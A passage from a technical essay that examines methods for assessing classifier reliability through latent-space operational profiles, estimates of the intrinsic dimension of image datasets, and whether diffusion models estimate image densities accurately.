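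| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Latent dimensions | 8 | 16 |
| Cells tested | 170,000 | 23,000 |
| Share of all cells, if coordinates run from 0 to 1 | 0.17% | 1 in 12 billion |
| Average failure rate, all tested cells counted equally | 0.107 | 0.238 |
| Estimated probability of misclassification | 0.037 | 0.234 |
| Test error | 0.024 | 0.085 |

They give no variance for either image dataset because their method of estimating each cell's failure rate did not provide one. They therefore give no upper confidence bound, which a reliability claim would normally include.

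The untested cells are another problem. Zhao and colleagues propose testing enough cells to cover, say, 99% of the operational profile, then assigning the rest either the worst possible failure rate or the average of the tested cells. With the worst-case rate, the last 1% of the profile adds 0.01 to *λ*, so an assessor could never claim a failure probability below 1%. The average adds less to *λ* but assumes that rare images are no harder than common ones. The MNIST results suggest that rare images are harder. The failure rate is 0.107 when all tested cells count equally and 0.037 when probable cells count for more, so the classifier did worse in the less probable cells.

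For CIFAR-10 the two rates are almost the same. A follow-up paper, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), attributes a similar result to a flat operational profile. Such a result could also mean that failure rates are unrelated to the profile, or that a wide kernel has smoothed away the real differences.

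### What compression preserves

It might seem that a code of 16 numbers must lose information that the assessor needs. In principle it need not. Let *q(z)* be the density of the codes of operational images. By the law of total probability,

$$\lambda = \int q(z)\,\Pr(\text{misclassification} \mid z)\,dz,$$

where the second factor is the failure rate among the true images with code *z*. This holds for any encoder, however crude. If an encoder gave every image the same code, the failure rate for that code would simply be the classifier's overall failure rate. Compression makes the profile easier to estimate, but it leaves more variation among the images behind each code, and the assessor must average over that variation correctly.

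The method decodes points from a latent cell into clean pictures and samples uniformly in a small ball around each one in pixel space, rather than averaging over the real images that share a code. Every pixel varies independently, as it might with camera noise, but real pictures with the same code can differ in more organised ways. Suppose the code for a street scene records the position and colour of a traffic light but not a smear of dirt on the lens. If the classifier fails only on the 1% of pictures with a smear, the true failure rate for that code is 1%. Random pixel noise practically never produces a smear, so the method would record a rate of zero.

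How much the encoder leaves out depends on the number of latent dimensions. Pope and colleagues' estimates of the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 range from 13 to 26. If the highest is right, a smooth map to 16 numbers must discard about ten independent directions of variation. Dong and colleagues compressed images taken by a simulated underwater vehicle from 196,608 values to 8. The decoded images kept the main features of the objects but blurred the background, which Dong and colleagues consider less important. That judgement is reasonable for identifying a pipe, but murky water in the background could be what causes a mistake.

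There is some evidence that decoded images are easier to classify than real ones. Byun and Rayadurgam generated 300,256 handwritten digits from a 32-dimensional latent space to find failures of a network that mislabelled 0.85% of real validation digits. The network's answer differed from the intended label on 1,000 of them, or 0.33%. They inspected these by hand and found 663 genuine failures; the rest were mislabelled or confusing to a person. The failure rate on generated digits was between a quarter and two-fifths of the rate on real ones, depending on whether the other 337 are counted.

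The estimate can also be too high. A classifier may fail on random pixel noise that its camera would never produce, and it may struggle with decoded pictures because they are blurrier than the photographs it was trained on. Either could help explain why the estimate for CIFAR-10 is nearly three times the test error. Zhao and colleagues interpret the high estimate as a lack of robustness. They may be right, but a lack of robustness contributes to *λ* only to the extent that such perturbed images occur in use.

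Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that an autoencoder may make the profile easier to learn but does not reduce the number of cells to test, because robustness concerns small changes in pixel space. A single latent cell corresponds to a great many small regions of pixel space, and the classifier may behave differently in each. Testing a sample of these regions gives a good average only if the sample is representative.

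### The later version of the method

Dong and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, no longer divide the latent space of images into cells. They take one ball in pixel space for each image in the dataset, and give it a weight $w_i$ equal to the estimated probability of its code. They then test a random sample of *k* balls. If $f_i$ is now the estimated failure rate in ball *i*, the overall estimate and its variance are

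$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^k w_i f_i, \qquad V = \frac{1}{(k-1)\,W}\sum_{i=1}^k w_i\,(f_i - \hat\lambda)^2,$$

where *W* is the sum of the *k* weights.

This keeps the number of balls from growing exponentially with the dimension, and the variance yields a confidence bound for images. But the bound covers only the uncertainty from testing a sample of the balls. Dong and colleagues explicitly assume that errors in the estimated profile and in each ball's failure rate are negligible by comparison, though they also list learning the profile from sparse, high-dimensional data as an unsolved problem. The formula also divides by *k* − 1 even when a few heavily weighted balls dominate the average, so it underestimates the variance.

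The weights appear to count the operational profile twice. Dong and colleagues assume that the dataset is a random sample from that profile, so common kinds of image already supply most of the balls, and weighting by probability favours them again. In the earlier example of a classifier that does worse at night, one image in ten was a night image and *λ* was 0.0059. If the two kinds fill equal volumes of latent space, day images have nine times the density of night images. With the extra weights, night images contribute 1.2% of the total instead of 10%, and the estimate falls to 0.0016. The weights would be correct if the balls were spread evenly over the latent space.

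This double weighting may explain a strange result for MNIST. The new estimate of the failure probability is 0.000474, about 77 times lower than the one from the original method. At that rate, the classifier would make about 5 mistakes on 10,000 test images, but it makes 235, a test error of 0.0235. In eight dimensions, double weighting can have an effect of this size. If the codes followed a standard Gaussian, an image at the 95th percentile of density would have about 600 times the weight of one at the 5th.

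For CIFAR-10, the new estimate is 0.315. Dong and colleagues also tested a second network after adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed images to make a classifier more robust. Its estimate was much lower, at 0.097, but its test error was 0.163, compared with 0.085 for the first network. If the test images represent actual use, as the method assumes, an assessor who went by the lower estimate would choose the network that makes nearly twice as many mistakes.

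Dong and colleagues applied the method to a decision tree with 11 inputs that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. In this one case, the result matched an independent, direct estimate from 100,000 random samples. The match supports the method's arithmetic, but the case involves neither images nor compression.

### Finding failures and monitoring inputs

Most other work with latent spaces has a less demanding goal than supporting a reliability claim. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) also fits a kernel density estimate to an autoencoder's codes, but uses it to choose where to search for failures. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) uses an autoencoder's density to reject generated test images that do not resemble the training data. In both cases, a poor density estimate wastes some tests or misses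 some failures, whereas in a reliability claim the same error directly affects *λ*.

Compressed representations are also used for monitoring. Byun and Rayadurgam's monitor for a prototype aircraft taxiing system scores each camera image by how close its code is to the centre of the Gaussian. The scores roughly matched how often situations such as a normal stretch of runway or one with skid marks appeared in the training data. But the classifier does not necessarily get unusual images wrong. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested this on simulated and measured radar images and concluded that detecting unusual inputs in latent space cannot replace measuring the classifier's performance.

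An assessor could also use features from a large pretrained network. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) fits densities to features from two families of such networks, CLIP and DINOv2. One test is to detect fog in street scenes, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A normalizing flow, which reshapes a Gaussian into a more complicated density through reversible steps, scored 0.78 with features from one CLIP network and 0.59 with features from a DINOv2 network. A simpler mixture of Gaussians scored 0.65 and 0.56. How unusual an image appears therefore depends on both the features and the density model. These scores measure how well unusual images are detected, so they do not establish whether the estimated probabilities are accurate enough to weight failure rates.

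Some recent reliability research does not use a latent density. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) and *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describe the operational profile by the probabilities of a limited number of input categories. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) assesses a classifier directly from its successes and failures in operation.

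## How many dimensions image datasets have

Published estimates of the intrinsic dimension of MNIST, whose images of digits have 784 pixels each, run from 7 to 706. Pope and colleagues report the lowest figures, and Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) report the highest in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*. That paper also introduced a way to estimate the dimension from a trained diffusion model.

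| Method | Estimate for MNIST | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths between neighbours | 7 | Pope and colleagues |
| Levina and Bickel's estimator | 7 to 14 | both |
| Ratio of the two nearest distances (TwoNN) | 15 | Pope and colleagues |
| GeoMLE | 25 | Pope and colleagues |
| Local principal component analysis | 38 | Stanczuk and colleagues |
| Diffusion model | 66 to 152, depending on the digit | Stanczuk and colleagues |
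| Probabilistic principal component analysis | 706 | Stanczuk and colleagues |

The figure of 706 can be discounted because probabilistic principal component analysis fits one flat surface to the whole dataset, so it counts a single curve that bends through 700 dimensions as 700-dimensional. The gap between 14 and 152 is harder to dismiss, and it greatly affects the number of images required. At a smoothness of 2 and an error of 0.1, the kernel formula gives $10^{9}$ images in 14 dimensions and $10^{78}$ in 152.

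### Neighbours that are far away

Levina and Bickel's estimator assumes that the density is constant, and the manifold flat, out to the neighbours it uses. In high dimensions those neighbours are far away. If a million points are spread evenly through a 26-dimensional ball of radius 1, a smaller ball of radius *r* around the centre contains about $10^6 r^{26}$ of them, which equals one when *r* is 0.59. The nearest point to the centre is therefore more than halfway to the edge of the data. In two dimensions it would be at a distance of 0.001. Ensuring a neighbour within 0.1 in 26 dimensions would take about $10^{26}$ points.

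At such distances the edge of the data lowers the estimate. Half the points in a 26-dimensional ball lie more than 97% of the way from the centre to the surface. A neighbourhood of radius 0.6 around one of these points extends into empty space, and the empty part grows as the radius increases. The number of neighbours therefore grows more slowly than $r^{26}$, so the formula gives a lower dimension.

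Curvature has the same effect even where there is no edge. On a *d*-dimensional sphere of radius 1, the rate at which new neighbours appear at a straight-line distance *r* is proportional to

$$r^{d-1}\left(1-\frac{r^2}{4}\right)^{(d-2)/2}.$$

The first factor is the growth on a flat manifold, and the second reduces it because the sphere curves back on itself. With *d* = 50 and neighbours at a distance of 1, the count grows about as fast as it would on a flat 35-dimensional manifold. Stanczuk and colleagues ran the estimator on a 50-dimensional sphere and got estimates of 35.5 dimensions with 5 neighbours and 34.0 with 20.

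They also made artificial pictures of squares and of blurred blobs with a known number of dimensions. The estimator gave between 8 and 9 for a true dimension of 10, between 14 and 16 for 20, and between 34 and 40 for 100. The last range overlaps with the 26 to 43 that Pope and colleagues report for ImageNet, which suggests that even 43 may be too low. The true dimension of ImageNet can't be calculated from these results, because the size of the bias depends on the number of images and the shape of the manifold.

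Some neighbour methods are more accurate. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) compared several on 2,000 points from a curved 128-dimensional manifold. Levina and Bickel's estimator was off by about 79 to 85 dimensions on average. Expected simplex skewness, which measures the shapes that neighbouring points form, was off by only 2 to 7, but its error was about 90 on a 512-dimensional sphere.

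### How much a sample can show

In 1992 the physicists Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle gave a simple limit on what counting close points can establish. They considered estimates based on how quickly the number of close pairs grows with distance. A sample of *n* points has about $n^2/2$ pairs. If the data have *d* dimensions, the share of pairs closer than a fraction *ρ* of the data's full width is about $\rho^d$. Below one such pair there is nothing to count, so (dropping the factor of 2)

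$$d \le \frac{2\log n}{\log(1/\rho)}.$$

| Number of images | Limit with *ρ* = 0.1 | Limit with *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 (CIFAR-10) | 9.6 | 32 |
| 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 12 | 41 |
| 6 billion (LAION-5B) | 20 | 65 |

Levina and Bickel's method needs a few neighbours near every point, whereas the limit above requires only one close pair anywhere in the sample, so the number of dimensions it can measure is half as large. For ImageNet, it can measure about 6 dimensions from neighbours within a tenth of the data's width and about 20 from neighbours within half the width. It can still return a larger number, because it converts any set of nearly equal distances into a high dimension, but a result of 26 or 43 then describes neighbourhoods that cover much of the dataset.

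A 2019 theorem by Jisu Kim, Alessandro Rinaldo and Larry Wasserman seems to contradict this. They proved that the probability of choosing the wrong dimension can fall faster than exponentially as the sample size $n$ grows. Their argument uses the shortest path that visits every point. If the data lie on a manifold of dimension $d_1$, a typical step on this path is about $n^{-1/d_1}$ long. Raising each step length to the power $d_1$ gives terms of about $1/n$, so their sum stays below a constant however large $n$ is. On a manifold of higher dimension $d_2$, the steps are longer and the same sum grows like $n^{1-d_1/d_2}$. A statistician can therefore tell the two cases apart by checking whether the sum exceeds the constant.

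To tell 26 dimensions from 52, this works well: with a million points the sum grows by a factor of 1,000. To tell 26 from 27, the factor is only $n^{1/27}$, or about 1.7. Meanwhile a manifold that is 10% larger in every direction multiplies the sum by $1.1^{26}$, which is about 12. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming well-behaved manifolds, with limits on curvature and density fixed in advance. Its bound on the chance of error has the form

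$$C^{\,n}\, n^{-(d_2/d_1-1)\,n},$$

where *C* depends on those limits. For 26 against 27 dimensions, the bound falls below 1 only when *n* exceeds $C^{26}$. That is 67 million if *C* is 2, and $10^{26}$ if it is 10. So the fast rate is real, but it may only begin at sample sizes that nobody has, and it offers no help to an assessor who cannot state the limits for photographs.

### The checks in the 2021 paper

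Pope and colleagues report a more revealing test in an appendix than the one with ten free inputs. They set the number of free inputs to BigGAN to seven different values and generated 10,000 pictures of basenji dogs at each.

| Free inputs | *k* = 3 | *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 6.1 | 11.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 19.0 |
| 32 | 16.0 | 27.9 |
| 64 | 20.0 | 31.9 |
| 128 | 20.0 | 31.3 |

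With *k* = 20, the estimate levels off near 32 whether 64 or 128 inputs vary. This could be the saturation expected from 10,000 images. But the number of free inputs is only an upper bound on the true dimension, and BigGAN may use its extra inputs for changes too slight to notice, or for changes that other inputs already produce. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but the artificial squares and blobs favour saturation, since their true dimension was 100.

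The table's estimates for 4, 8 and 16 inputs exceed the upper bound, so they must be too high. Pope and colleagues attribute this to the upward bias of large *k*. A sheet that folds back near itself could also cause it, because a wide neighbourhood would then include points from several folds. The estimator therefore does not always underestimate dimension, and its results for the simplest datasets may be too high.

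The table also supports the earlier suspicion that the 2021 figures correct the same bias twice. Dividing the figures for two inputs by (*k* − 2)/(*k* − 1) nearly removes their dependence on *k*, giving 2.2 at *k* = 3 and 2.3 at *k* = 20. Results from a separate implementation also support the suspicion. Stanczuk and colleagues used a published software package and got 14.1 for MNIST from 5 neighbours and 13.3 from 20. The 2021 figures are 11 and 13, which become 14.7 and 13.7 after the same division.

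In another experiment, Pope and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 that varied independently in up to 2,560 directions. At the maximum, the noisy images had at least 2,560 dimensions, but the estimates were 136, 178 and 197 for *k* = 3, 4 and 5. With noise in 256 directions, the estimates were between 20 and 28, barely above the 13 to 21 for the original images. Pope and colleagues attribute the underestimates to too few samples, and add that the ordinary differences between pictures may outweigh the noise. Both explanations are plausible. The result also slightly supports the view that image datasets are low-dimensional. The estimator can return 197 from 60,000 small images, so it has no fixed upper limit near 43, and something about photographs must keep their estimates lower than those for noise.

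They also tried three other estimators.

| Estimator | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levina and Bickel, *k* = 5 | 11 | 14 | 18 | 21 |
| GeoMLE | 25 | 21 | 93 | 96 |
| TwoNN | 15 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Shortest paths | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

GeoMLE repeats Levina and Bickel's calculation for neighbourhoods of several sizes and tries to correct for curvature and uneven density. TwoNN uses only the ratio of an image's distances to its second and first nearest neighbours. The fourth method measures distance along chains of neighbouring images. For CIFAR-10, Levina and Bickel's method gives 21 dimensions, GeoMLE 96, TwoNN 11 and the fourth method 7. The methods also rank the datasets differently, with TwoNN giving MNIST more dimensions than CIFAR-10.

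Pope and colleagues preferred Levina and Bickel's method because it was the only one that estimated about 10 dimensions for basenji pictures generated from ten free inputs. This is a reasonable test, but the pictures' true dimension could again be lower than 10, and a method that is accurate at 10 dimensions may be inaccurate at 100. GeoMLE, which they set aside, was accurate on high-dimensional cubes.

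### Counting directions with a diffusion model

Stanczuk and colleagues propose a method that uses the score instead of searching for neighbours. Adding a little noise to every pixel of one photograph of the object on the turntable moves the corresponding point off the loop, and the score there points almost straight back towards the loop. The score therefore has a large component in each direction perpendicular to the loop and almost none along it.

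To estimate the dimension at one image, the method makes four times as many noisy copies of it as there are pixels, each with fresh noise, and computes the score at each copy. It puts these score vectors into a matrix and finds the singular values, which measure how much the vectors vary in each independent direction. Directions perpendicular to the manifold have large singular values and directions along it have small ones, so the number of small values is the dimension. For the turntable there should be 49,151 large values and one small one. Since none of the values is exactly zero, the method separates large from small at the largest drop between consecutive values.

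Stanczuk and colleagues prove that the score points directly toward the manifold as the noise approaches zero, if the density is smooth and never falls below some positive value. In their tests, the count was 51 for the 50-dimensional sphere, 100 for the 100-dimensional squares and 98 for the blobs, much closer to the true dimensions than the neighbour estimates. They attribute this advantage to the network's inductive bias.

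For MNIST they report one figure per digit, from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9. As a check, they trained autoencoders with codes of different lengths. The reconstruction error was still falling steeply at code lengths close to the neighbour estimates and began to level off near 152. This is evidence against a dimension of 14, though weaker than it looks, because a code may need more numbers than the manifold has dimensions. For example, a loop has one dimension, but a continuous code needs two numbers to give every point on it a different value. Extra numbers can also reduce the error if training fails to find the shortest code.

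The figure of 152 may be too high for other reasons. It is the largest estimate among the images of that digit, so it does not describe a typical 9. Stanczuk and colleagues use the maximum because it worked best in their tests. This makes some sense, since uneven density along the manifold can only make the method miss dimensions. But if the network fails to learn the pull back to the manifold in some direction, the method counts that direction as an extra dimension, and taking the maximum favours such errors.

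### How density changes with noise

A second diffusion-based method, FLIPD, measures how quickly the density falls as the noise increases. Kamkari and colleagues introduced it in 2024. Take an image *x* on a manifold of dimension *d* in a space of *D* pixel values, and add noise with standard deviation *σ* to the whole dataset. Noise spreads each image over a volume proportional to $\sigma^D$, which lowers the density at *x*. On the other hand, the share of images close enough to contribute at *x* grows like $\sigma^d$. The density at *x* is therefore proportional to $\sigma^{d-D}$, and

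$$d = D + \lim_{\sigma\to 0}\frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(x)}{\partial \log\sigma}.$$

Doubling a small amount of noise divides the density on the turntable loop by 2 to the power 49,151.

The score is enough to compute this slope. Adding Gaussian noise spreads probability in the way that heat spreads through a solid, so the density obeys the heat equation $\partial_\sigma p_\sigma = \sigma\,\Delta p_\sigma$, where Δ is the sum of the second derivatives over all pixel values. Multiplying by *σ* and dividing by $p_\sigma$ gives

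$$\frac{\partial\log p_\sigma}{\partial\log\sigma} = \sigma^2\left(\nabla\!\cdot s_\sigma + \|s_\sigma\|^2\right),$$

where $s_\sigma$ is the score.

Kamkari and colleagues proved the limit only for flat manifolds. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) extended the proof to smooth curved manifolds, and to collections of manifolds with different dimensions, as long as there is a gap between them. The proof requires that the density be continuous and positive at *x* and that the model have learned the score exactly.

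Seo, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation*, worked out the errors at a fixed amount of noise. With the exact score, the estimate differs from *d* by at most a constant times $\sigma^2$. Estimating the same quantity from *n* images adds a squared error of order

$$\frac{1}{n\,\sigma^d},$$

and no method can do better in the worst case over densities of a given smoothness. Ignoring constants, an error of about one dimension at *σ* = 0.32 and *d* = 26 requires $10^{13}$ images. That is the familiar number of neighbourhoods of that width. At the finest scale their theorem covers, the squared error shrinks at exactly the rate for estimating the density itself.

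Their derivation also shows what a diffusion model would do if it fitted its training images perfectly. The FLIPD estimate would become

$$\hat d(x) = \frac{\sum_i \|X_i-x\|^2\, w_i}{\sigma^2\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i = e^{-\|X_i-x\|^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where the $X_i$ are the training images. This is a weighted average of squared distances to neighbours. A perfectly trained diffusion model is therefore a neighbour method, with the same hunger for data, and at small *σ* it gives a dimension of zero at every training image. Any advantage over neighbour distances has to come from what the network assumes about the gaps between images. If those assumptions suit photographs, as the experiments by Kadkhodaie and colleagues suggest, the estimates may be good, but the theorems do not guarantee it.

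In the benchmark by Yeats and colleagues, FLIPD's error depended heavily on the network architecture. On a 32-dimensional torus, FLIPD was off by 3.3 dimensions with one architecture and by 30.5 with another, at the same noise level and with the same 2,000 points. Levina and Bickel's estimator was off by about 3.

Small errors in the score are a particular problem when there are far more pixels than dimensions. Osada (2026), in *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, tested the methods on mixtures of curved manifolds with 10, 80 and 200 dimensions in a space of 3,072, the pixel dimension of CIFAR-10. FLIPD was off by 1,241 dimensions on average and the singular-value method by 2,986. Osada attributes FLIPD's failure to the way it sums over every direction, so that small errors from nearly 3,000 directions perpendicular to the manifold add up and outweigh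 the few dimensions of interest. The singular-value method was also inaccurate in a space of 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, where it was off by about 20 on shapes with one to three dimensions.

Osada's correction looks at the second derivatives of the negative log density. Their matrix has eigenvalues near $1/\sigma^2$ in perpendicular directions and near zero along the manifold. Instead of adding the eigenvalues up, the method passes each one, *λ*, through a filter and adds the results:

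$$\hat d = \sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{1}{1+(|\lambda_i|/\kappa)^4},\qquad \kappa = \frac{0.1}{\sigma^2}.$$

Each direction along the manifold adds nearly 1 to the total and each perpendicular direction adds nearly 0, so moderate errors in the eigenvalues hardly change the result. On the mixture above, the average error fell to 5.2. The method needs a clear gap between the two groups of eigenvalues, which a user can check for. But Osada trained the networks on 500,000 samples of artificial shapes and concedes that nobody knows whether a network trained on real photographs has learned these second derivatives correctly.

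Results for real images so far are mostly rankings. Osada sorted pictures from SVHN, CIFAR-10 and a subset of LAION by estimated dimension. Pictures with plain backgrounds had low estimates, and cluttered or finely textured ones had high estimates. Font-Quer Roset, Mohan and Scaife (2025), in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models*, applied the singular-value method to radio images of galaxies. Neighbour estimates rose from 9 for the most typical group of galaxies to 40 for the least typical. The diffusion estimates followed the same trend but were much larger. They suggest that the difference may reflect both a low bias in neighbour methods and the noise in radio images. The size of the diffusion estimates should be treated with caution, because the paper reports 328 noisy copies per image, while the original method uses 20,736. With 328 vectors, the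 method can find at most 328 of the 5,184 directions to be perpendicular to the data, so every estimate should be above 4,800, yet some of the plotted values are below 100.

### Whether one number exists

All these methods give an estimate for each image. The estimates vary, as one would expect if different kinds of picture lie on separate manifolds, the hypothesis that Brown and colleagues tested in 2023, so a single figure for the dataset can be misleading. If half the images have a local dimension of 10 and half have 200, the harmonic mean used in the corrected version of Levina and Bickel's method is 19. By the kernel formula, 19 dimensions would require about $10^{11.5}$ images, but the half with dimension 10 needs $10^7$ and the half with dimension 200 needs $10^{102}$.

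Even a set of separate manifolds may be too simple a model. In 2024 Yi Wang and Zhiren Wang argued that the local dimension changes even within one connected family of images, and proposed that image data form a CW complex. A CW complex consists of pieces of different dimensions glued together along their edges, such as a disc with a thread attached. For example, images from a camera pointed at an empty road may vary only with the light. When a car comes into view, its position, colour and shape add several dimensions. But at first the car covers just a few pixels at the edge of the frame, so the images with and without a car form a single connected family.

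Leung and colleagues require a gap between manifolds, and theorems that assume a limit on the reach rule out crossings. Martinez, Tang and Lin (2026), in *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning*, allow smooth manifolds of different dimensions to cross at an angle. They prove that a method based on diffusion models finds the number of manifolds and the dimension of each as the sample grows without limit. Their manifolds have no edges, so their theory does not cover a thread glued to the rim of a disc.

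Guth and colleagues measured a local dimension close to the number of pixel values around some images, and they doubt that photographs lie on low-dimensional pieces at all. They estimated the dimension from the slope of their model's log density, as FLIPD does, and found that the dimension changes with the content of the image and the size of the neighbourhood. But a high estimate in a small neighbourhood does not by itself rule out low-dimensional structure, because noise and fine texture also produce high estimates.

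### Noise, rounding and scale

The denoising error gives a simple way to calculate a dataset's dimension. For the disc pictures, which have five dimensions, the best possible denoiser had a squared error of $5\sigma^2$. Yeats and colleagues show that whenever the data lie exactly on a manifold and $\sigma$ is small, this error divided by $\sigma^2$ equals the dimension, because the denoiser can't detect noise that moves an image along the manifold.

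Now suppose that the camera had already blurred the manifold with noise of standard deviation *τ* in each perpendicular direction. The denoiser can no longer tell camera noise from added noise. By the usual formula for separating two Gaussians, it leaves an error of $\tau^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ in each of those directions, and the apparent dimension is at least

$$d+(D-d)\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}.$$

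When *σ* is much smaller than *τ*, this is nearly *D*. Even when *σ* is ten times *τ*, an ImageNet photograph with 43 true dimensions appears to have more than 1,500, because camera noise adds about a hundredth of a dimension for each of the other 150,485 directions. For camera noise to add only one dimension, *σ* would have to be 388 times *τ*. If the camera noise has a size of one brightness level, out of the 256 a pixel can take, that *σ* is larger than the whole brightness range.

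Such noise barely changes the distances between neighbouring images. If two photographs differ by 50 brightness levels in a typical pixel value, camera noise of one level increases the distance between them by about 0.04%. Much of the disagreement over MNIST may also arise because different methods measure the data at different scales. Stanczuk and colleagues set their smallest noise level at 0.009, which is about two brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, while neighbour methods work at the distance between neighbouring images. The two kinds of method can therefore give very different answers without either being wrong.

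Rounding further complicates estimates at the finest scales. Image files usually store brightness in whole levels, so the possible images are isolated points. When the added noise is far smaller than one level, a denoiser can recover the original exactly by rounding each value, and the apparent dimension is zero. As the noise increases past one level, the small random differences between pictures start to count towards the dimension, which jumps. It then falls again as the noise hides first the grain, then the texture and finally the whole picture.

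Yeats and colleagues observed the falling part of this curve in Stable Diffusion 3.5, a model that generates images from text. They used 100 cat pictures generated by the model and estimated the dimension in its latent space, which has 16,384 dimensions. At low noise the estimates included most of those dimensions, and at high noise they approached zero. Unless the estimate stays constant over some range of noise levels, there is no natural level at which to read off a dimension, and the result depends on the level chosen.

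### The case for choosing a scale

Defenders of the low estimates can accept all of this and reply that an assessor does not need the dimension at the finest scale. Camera grain rarely decides whether a picture shows a red or a green light. What an assessor needs to know is how many images fall within some chosen distance *h* of a given one, and a dimension measured at that scale helps to answer this. If *d(s)* is the apparent dimension at distance *s*, and the whole dataset lies within distance 1, the share of images within *h* is

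$$\exp\!\left(-\int_h^1 d(s)\,\frac{ds}{s}\right).$$

Only scales between *h* and 1 enter the integral, so a dimension in the thousands at the scale of single brightness steps does not affect a kernel estimate with a bandwidth of 0.6. On this reading, the low result for a 50-dimensional sphere correctly describes how the number of points in a neighbourhood grows with its radius, at the distances where the sample has points.

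The reply is sound within limits, and it also explains why the low estimates remain useful for comparing datasets, but it does not help an assessor who wants a finer estimate than the present sample allows. Suppose that the nearest neighbour in a sample of a million images is at a distance of 0.6, and that the neighbour distances indicate 26 dimensions. Halving the distance takes $2^{26}$ times as many images, about 67 million times, if the dimension stays at 26 between 0.6 and 0.3. If the dimension rises to 100 over that range, the factor is about $10^{30}$. The existing million images contain almost no pairs at those distances, so neighbour counts cannot show which case holds. A diffusion model can provide an estimate, but it depends on assumptions built into the network about images it was not trained on.

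## Whether generative models estimate the density accurately

Those built-in assumptions may be right, because diffusion models generate new pictures that look real, and networks trained on separate sets of photographs give largely similar results. But a model could pass both tests without assigning the accurate probabilities that an assessor needs.

### Agreement and accuracy

Kadkhodaie and colleagues separate two sources of error in a learned density. Model variance is the error that changes with the training sample, and model bias is the error that remains with any amount of data because the network's inductive bias does not match the true density. Comparing two networks trained on separate images measures only the variance.

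Suppose half of a car's pictures are taken by day, with a brightness near 0.8, and half by night, with a brightness near 0.2. Two engineers each collect 100,000 pictures and fit a single bell curve to the brightness. Their curves are almost identical, and both peak at 0.5, a brightness that hardly any picture has. The density estimate therefore has a variance close to zero but a large bias.

The realism of a model's samples does not measure its bias. A model could generate flawless day pictures but never a night picture, and a person checking each sample would find nothing wrong. Kadkhodaie and colleagues treat visual quality as a rough sign of low bias but warn that it is no guarantee.

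Automatic measures of quality have a similar weakness. The most common one, the Fréchet inception distance, compares generated and real images by the averages and covariances of features that a classifier network computes from them. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, tracked this distance while training diffusion models on CIFAR-10. The distance to the training images stayed nearly equal to the distance to test images, even as a model went from generating new pictures to copying training images. The two sets of real images have nearly the same distribution, so a model that is close to one is close to the other. Marion and Wu also point out that classifier-free guidance, a common way to make generated pictures look better, makes the likelihood worse.

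Even the variance is larger than the generated pictures suggest. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (Pavlova and Wei, 2025) repeated the experiment with two sets of 100,000 faces and then tested both networks on images with very little noise. The cosine similarity between the directions in which the two networks moved each image was high at a noise level of 1 but fell to 0.55 at 0.001, an angle of about 57 degrees. At noise levels below 0.05, denoising moved the images further from the clean originals.

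These errors are hard to see in a picture, but they can greatly affect the bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the most weight to low noise. The training method is partly responsible, since networks that Pavlova and Wei trained to predict the score directly diverged less.

Guth and colleagues trained two networks down to much lower noise levels and estimate that the networks' densities still differ by about 0.1 decibels per pixel, a factor of 1.023. This is small compared with the differences between images, which are typically around 10 decibels per pixel, but over the 4,096 pixels of a greyscale image it compounds to a factor of about $10^{41}$.

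### Tests with a known answer

To measure bias, researchers need data whose true density they know, which in practice means artificial data. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' networks fell short of the best possible denoising on the disc pictures and on two other low-dimensional datasets, so low dimension alone does not remove the bias.

Pavlova and Wei used a much simpler test, comparing three training methods on three mixtures of Gaussians with 100,000 points in two dimensions. At a smoothness of 2, the kernel formula gives an error of about 0.02 for a sample of this size (ignoring constants), so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain large errors. All three methods recovered the score well when the clusters were round and well separated. When the clusters were long and thin, the plain denoiser made large errors in the sparse tails, and the two methods that fit the score directly did better.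 When twelve elongated clusters formed a spiral, all three methods failed, and the learned scores pointed straight towards the centre instead of following the curve.

Pavlova and Wei infer that diffusion models have probably not learned the fine structure of face images, which is surely more complicated than a spiral. This inference is plausible but uncertain, because an inductive bias that suits photographs may not suit points on a spiral. The results on permuted faces showed how much the match between network and data matters.

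No general theorem guarantees that a generative model estimates the density accurately. Guth and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that a low value of their training objective implies an accurate density. They conjecture an inequality that would limit how much the error in the log density varies across images, but even this inequality would not bound the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

### What a likelihood score can guarantee

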